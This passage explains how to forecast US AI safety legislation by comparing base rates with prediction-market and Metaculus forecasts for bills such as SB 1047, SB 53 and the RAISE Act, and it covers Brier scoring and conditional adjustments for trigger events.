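Congress is more likely to enact a statute by the end of 2028 than to have enforceable duties in effect by then. The TAKE IT DOWN Act gave platforms a year to prepare. With a similar delay, only a law signed in 2027 would bind developers in time. Spreading the 12% chance of a statute evenly over two years puts 6% in 2027. Since Congress tends to finish large bills late, 4% is a better estimate.

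### How public forecasts of AI laws have fared

Several websites publish probabilities for events like these. Metaculus and Good Judgment Open combine their users' forecasts. People bet real money on Kalshi and Polymarket, and they mostly use play money on Manifold. A contract that costs 45 cents and pays $1 if an event happens implies a probability of about 45%.

Early forecasts put the chance of a federal AI law in 2025 much too high. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation* stood at 65%, with 25 forecasters. In May, a Yes contract in Kalshi's *AI regulation becomes federal law this year* cost 45 cents. Quiver Quantitative later reported the Kalshi market at 6%, and Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025* shows that the price had fallen to one cent by December. A similar Polymarket question, archived in Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety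 bill in 2025*, resolved No.

Some decline is normal, because every month without a law leaves less time for one. If 65% had been right in January, the deadline formula would still have given about 30% with four months left. Metaculus showed 5% by September, so forecasters had also concluded that their first estimates were too high.

The pattern may be repeating. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027* reported a Polymarket price of 27 cents in April 2026, up ten points in a week, but warned that the market held so little money that small orders could move the price. ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027* put the probability at 9% by June 3. No such law had passed by early December.

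| Question | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal AI regulation in 2025, Metaculus | 65% in January | 5% in September | No broad AI law passed |
| Federal AI regulation in 2025, Kalshi | 45% in May | 1% in December | No qualifying law by then |
| Federal AI safety bill in 2026, Polymarket | 27% in April | 9% in June | None by early December |

The first two rows concern the same year and the third is still open, so these are not three independent tests. One or two outcomes can't prove that forecasters were badly calibrated, because an event correctly given a 45% chance still fails to happen 55% of the time. But a forecaster who had started from congressional pass rates would have been much closer.

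Questions with similar titles can also count different things. The Kalshi contract stayed open after President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in May 2025, so that law did not settle it. Doubt about whether the act would count may have supported the contract's 45-cent price. Under the rules of Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026*, a ban on exporting AI software could count, and the price in March implied a 32% chance. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* required binding rules aimed specifically at AI and excluded executive orders, research funding and general technology laws, which makes it a good template for a question about safety duties.

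The RAND question's final forecast was 1%, and it resolved No. Final forecasts are weak evidence of skill because the answer is often nearly known by then. Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) also closed at 1%, a day after Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

The forecasts made before governors decided are more informative. On September 20, 2024, nine days before the veto, Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047* gave the bill a 77% chance of being vetoed and a 23% chance of becoming law. On December 16, 2025, three days before Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Manifold's *Status of the RAISE Act in New York on January 1, 2026* gave that bill a 43% chance of being law by the new year.

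Forecasters can use the *Brier score* to compare their forecasts with base rates. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

| Would the bill become law? | Base rate | Market | Outcome | Base-rate score | Market score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 85% | 23% | No | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| RAISE Act | 80% | 43% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.32 |
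| Average | | | | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The 85% reflects California's veto rate of about 15%. The 80% is the share of the other industry-related AI bills from 2025 that governors signed (16 of 20). The market did better on average, but two bills are too few to show which method is better. The base rate would have been far more accurate for the RAISE Act and far less accurate for SB 1047.

The RAISE market also had a January 1 deadline, which the base rate doesn't account for, and an awkward definition. Its creator had said that a weakened bill would count but a near-verbatim copy of SB 53 would not. After the signing, it was unclear which of these the new text was. According to Manifold, the creator sold the position, gave both texts to two AI models, and resolved the question as "Has become law" when they agreed. The dispute probably doesn't explain the low price in December, because a near-copy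 of SB 53 would have resolved the question as "Not approved by the legislature", which traders gave only a 0.9% chance. They mostly doubted that Hochul would sign in time.

Such doubts can change quickly. The forecast for Good Judgment Open's *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* (2025) rose by almost 28 points in one day, to 58.8%.

The closest thing to a large test of base rates for legislation in general is the 2018 study by Eidelman and colleagues. Guessing each chamber's more common outcome was usually right, but it led to more than twice as many mistakes as the study's full model.

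### The objection that landmark laws break the pattern

Critics of base rates argue that important laws are exceptions. Most bills die unnoticed in committee, while landmark laws tend to follow a crisis, an election or a leader's decision. If so, a forecaster can learn little about a landmark bill by counting ordinary ones.

Forecasters made this argument about SB 1047 before the veto. In the online discussion *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, one participant asked why anyone would go so far above the usual 15% veto rate. Another replied that the bill was too unusual for that rate to be much use, and put the chance of a veto at 80%. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, had publicly opposed this state bill from her own party. Newsom was also thought to want national office, which gave him reasons to avoid offending party leaders and large technology companies.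 A third participant noted that seven Democrats had voted against the bill and others had not voted.

Those details helped the forecast more than a better reference class would have. CalMatters reports that Newsom vetoed about 18% of the bills passed in the final days of the 2024 session, and using that rate instead of 15% would barely have changed the result.

Events have also affected federal proposals. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Representative Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to support the June draft. Her co-sponsor, Representative Obernolte, had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to back preemption.

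The objection shows that a rate needs adjusting, but not that it is useless. A crisis or a leader's choice has its own probability, which a forecaster can estimate and combine with the rate:

P(law) = P(trigger) × P(law | trigger) + P(no trigger) × P(law | no trigger)

For a federal safety statute, suppose there is a 20% chance of an AI disaster by the end of 2028 that makes leaders of both parties want a law. Suppose also that the chance of Congress passing one is 35% after such a disaster and 6% without one. The total is 0.20 × 0.35 + 0.80 × 0.06, or about 12%. These inputs are judgments chosen to illustrate the method, so the match with the earlier forecast is not independent support for it. A forecaster can use them to update the forecast, which would rise to 35% if the disaster happened and fall if 2028 passed without one.

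Past rates already include years with crises and elections, so raising the average rate to account for a possible crisis would count its effect twice. The rate for years without such a trigger must be below the average. The change in control of Congress has already happened and is included in the 12% estimate for preemption, so it should not raise the forecast again.

The definition of a trigger also has to be narrow enough to exclude most serious incidents. In 2026, Mythos and the hacks by OpenAI's agents increased concern in Congress, but neither had produced a safety statute by early December. If a forecaster gave every serious incident a 35% chance of leading to a law, the overall forecast would soon be far too high.

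Leaders can also respond without a statute. Brennen reports that the Trump administration, while opposing state rules, has restricted or delayed the release of some advanced models on national-security grounds. This helps explain why forecasts are higher for questions that count more than statutes. In September 2025, Metaculus gave a 35% chance that the United States would require safety checks for AI models, through a law, regulation, or executive order, before January 20, 2029. That is compatible with a 12% forecast for a statute alone.

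### SB 53 after SB 1047

California tests both views, because the same governor vetoed one frontier bill and signed the next. After the veto in September 2024, a forecaster could have estimated the chance that California would enact safety duties for frontier developers by the end of 2025. The general rate for a new frontier bill, about 10%, would have been far too low, because both chambers had just passed a stricter bill.

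Estimating the governor's decision separately gives a better answer. A forecaster could have given the legislature a 70% chance of passing a milder bill and Newsom a 60% chance of signing it, which multiply to 42%. Such inputs are easier to choose in hindsight, but Manifold users gave a California AI safety bill a similar chance, 47%, in June 2025, before the outcome was known. Testing the 40% rate for bills revised after a veto against SB 53 would be unfair, because SB 53 is one of the cases used to calculate that rate.

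Traders commenting on Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session* disagreed about Governor Newsom. One thought he was trying to please both sides and had named advisers who would appeal to each. Another predicted that powerful opponents would get their veto again on the next bill. The first reading fits what followed, since a working group Newsom convened supplied the basis for SB 53.

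By September 2025, the evidence was much clearer. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* judged SB 53 more likely to be signed than SB 1047 because it required only transparency, relied on the working group's recommendations and had Anthropic's endorsement. The general signing rate of about 80% also suggested that Newsom would sign it, and he did.

The objection therefore explains the veto well, but the eventual law much less well. No disaster or election forced SB 53 through. A bill with known support came back in a form that met some of the governor's objections, and a forecaster could have followed each step. It is most useful to start with the rate and adjust it only for evidence specific to the decision, such as a veto threat or an endorsement from a former opponent.

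### Common errors

Forecasters most often start too high by using the 12% rate for all AI bills instead of the 8% rate for bills that bind companies. The error grows when the forecast covers many bills. For eight independent bills, the chance that at least one becomes law is 64% at the 12% rate and 49% at the 8% rate.

Treating passage as enforcement causes a larger error when the deadline is close. A forecaster who gives a 45% chance that another state will enact a frontier law in 2027 would also give a 45% chance of enforceable duties that year, when the realistic figure is about 5%. Forecasts of enactment can also be too low if the forecaster discounts for preemption when it explicitly doesn't affect how the question resolves, as in the Manifold question on the RAISE Act.

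Bills that made the news are a poor sample because they leave out most of the failures. CSIS names five state measures as signs of an emerging consensus on safety frameworks: SB 53, the RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Three of the five (60%) became law. The five are useful for comparing what such measures require, but they overstate how often proposals become law. The full list of 16 proposals has the same three successes, a rate of 19%.
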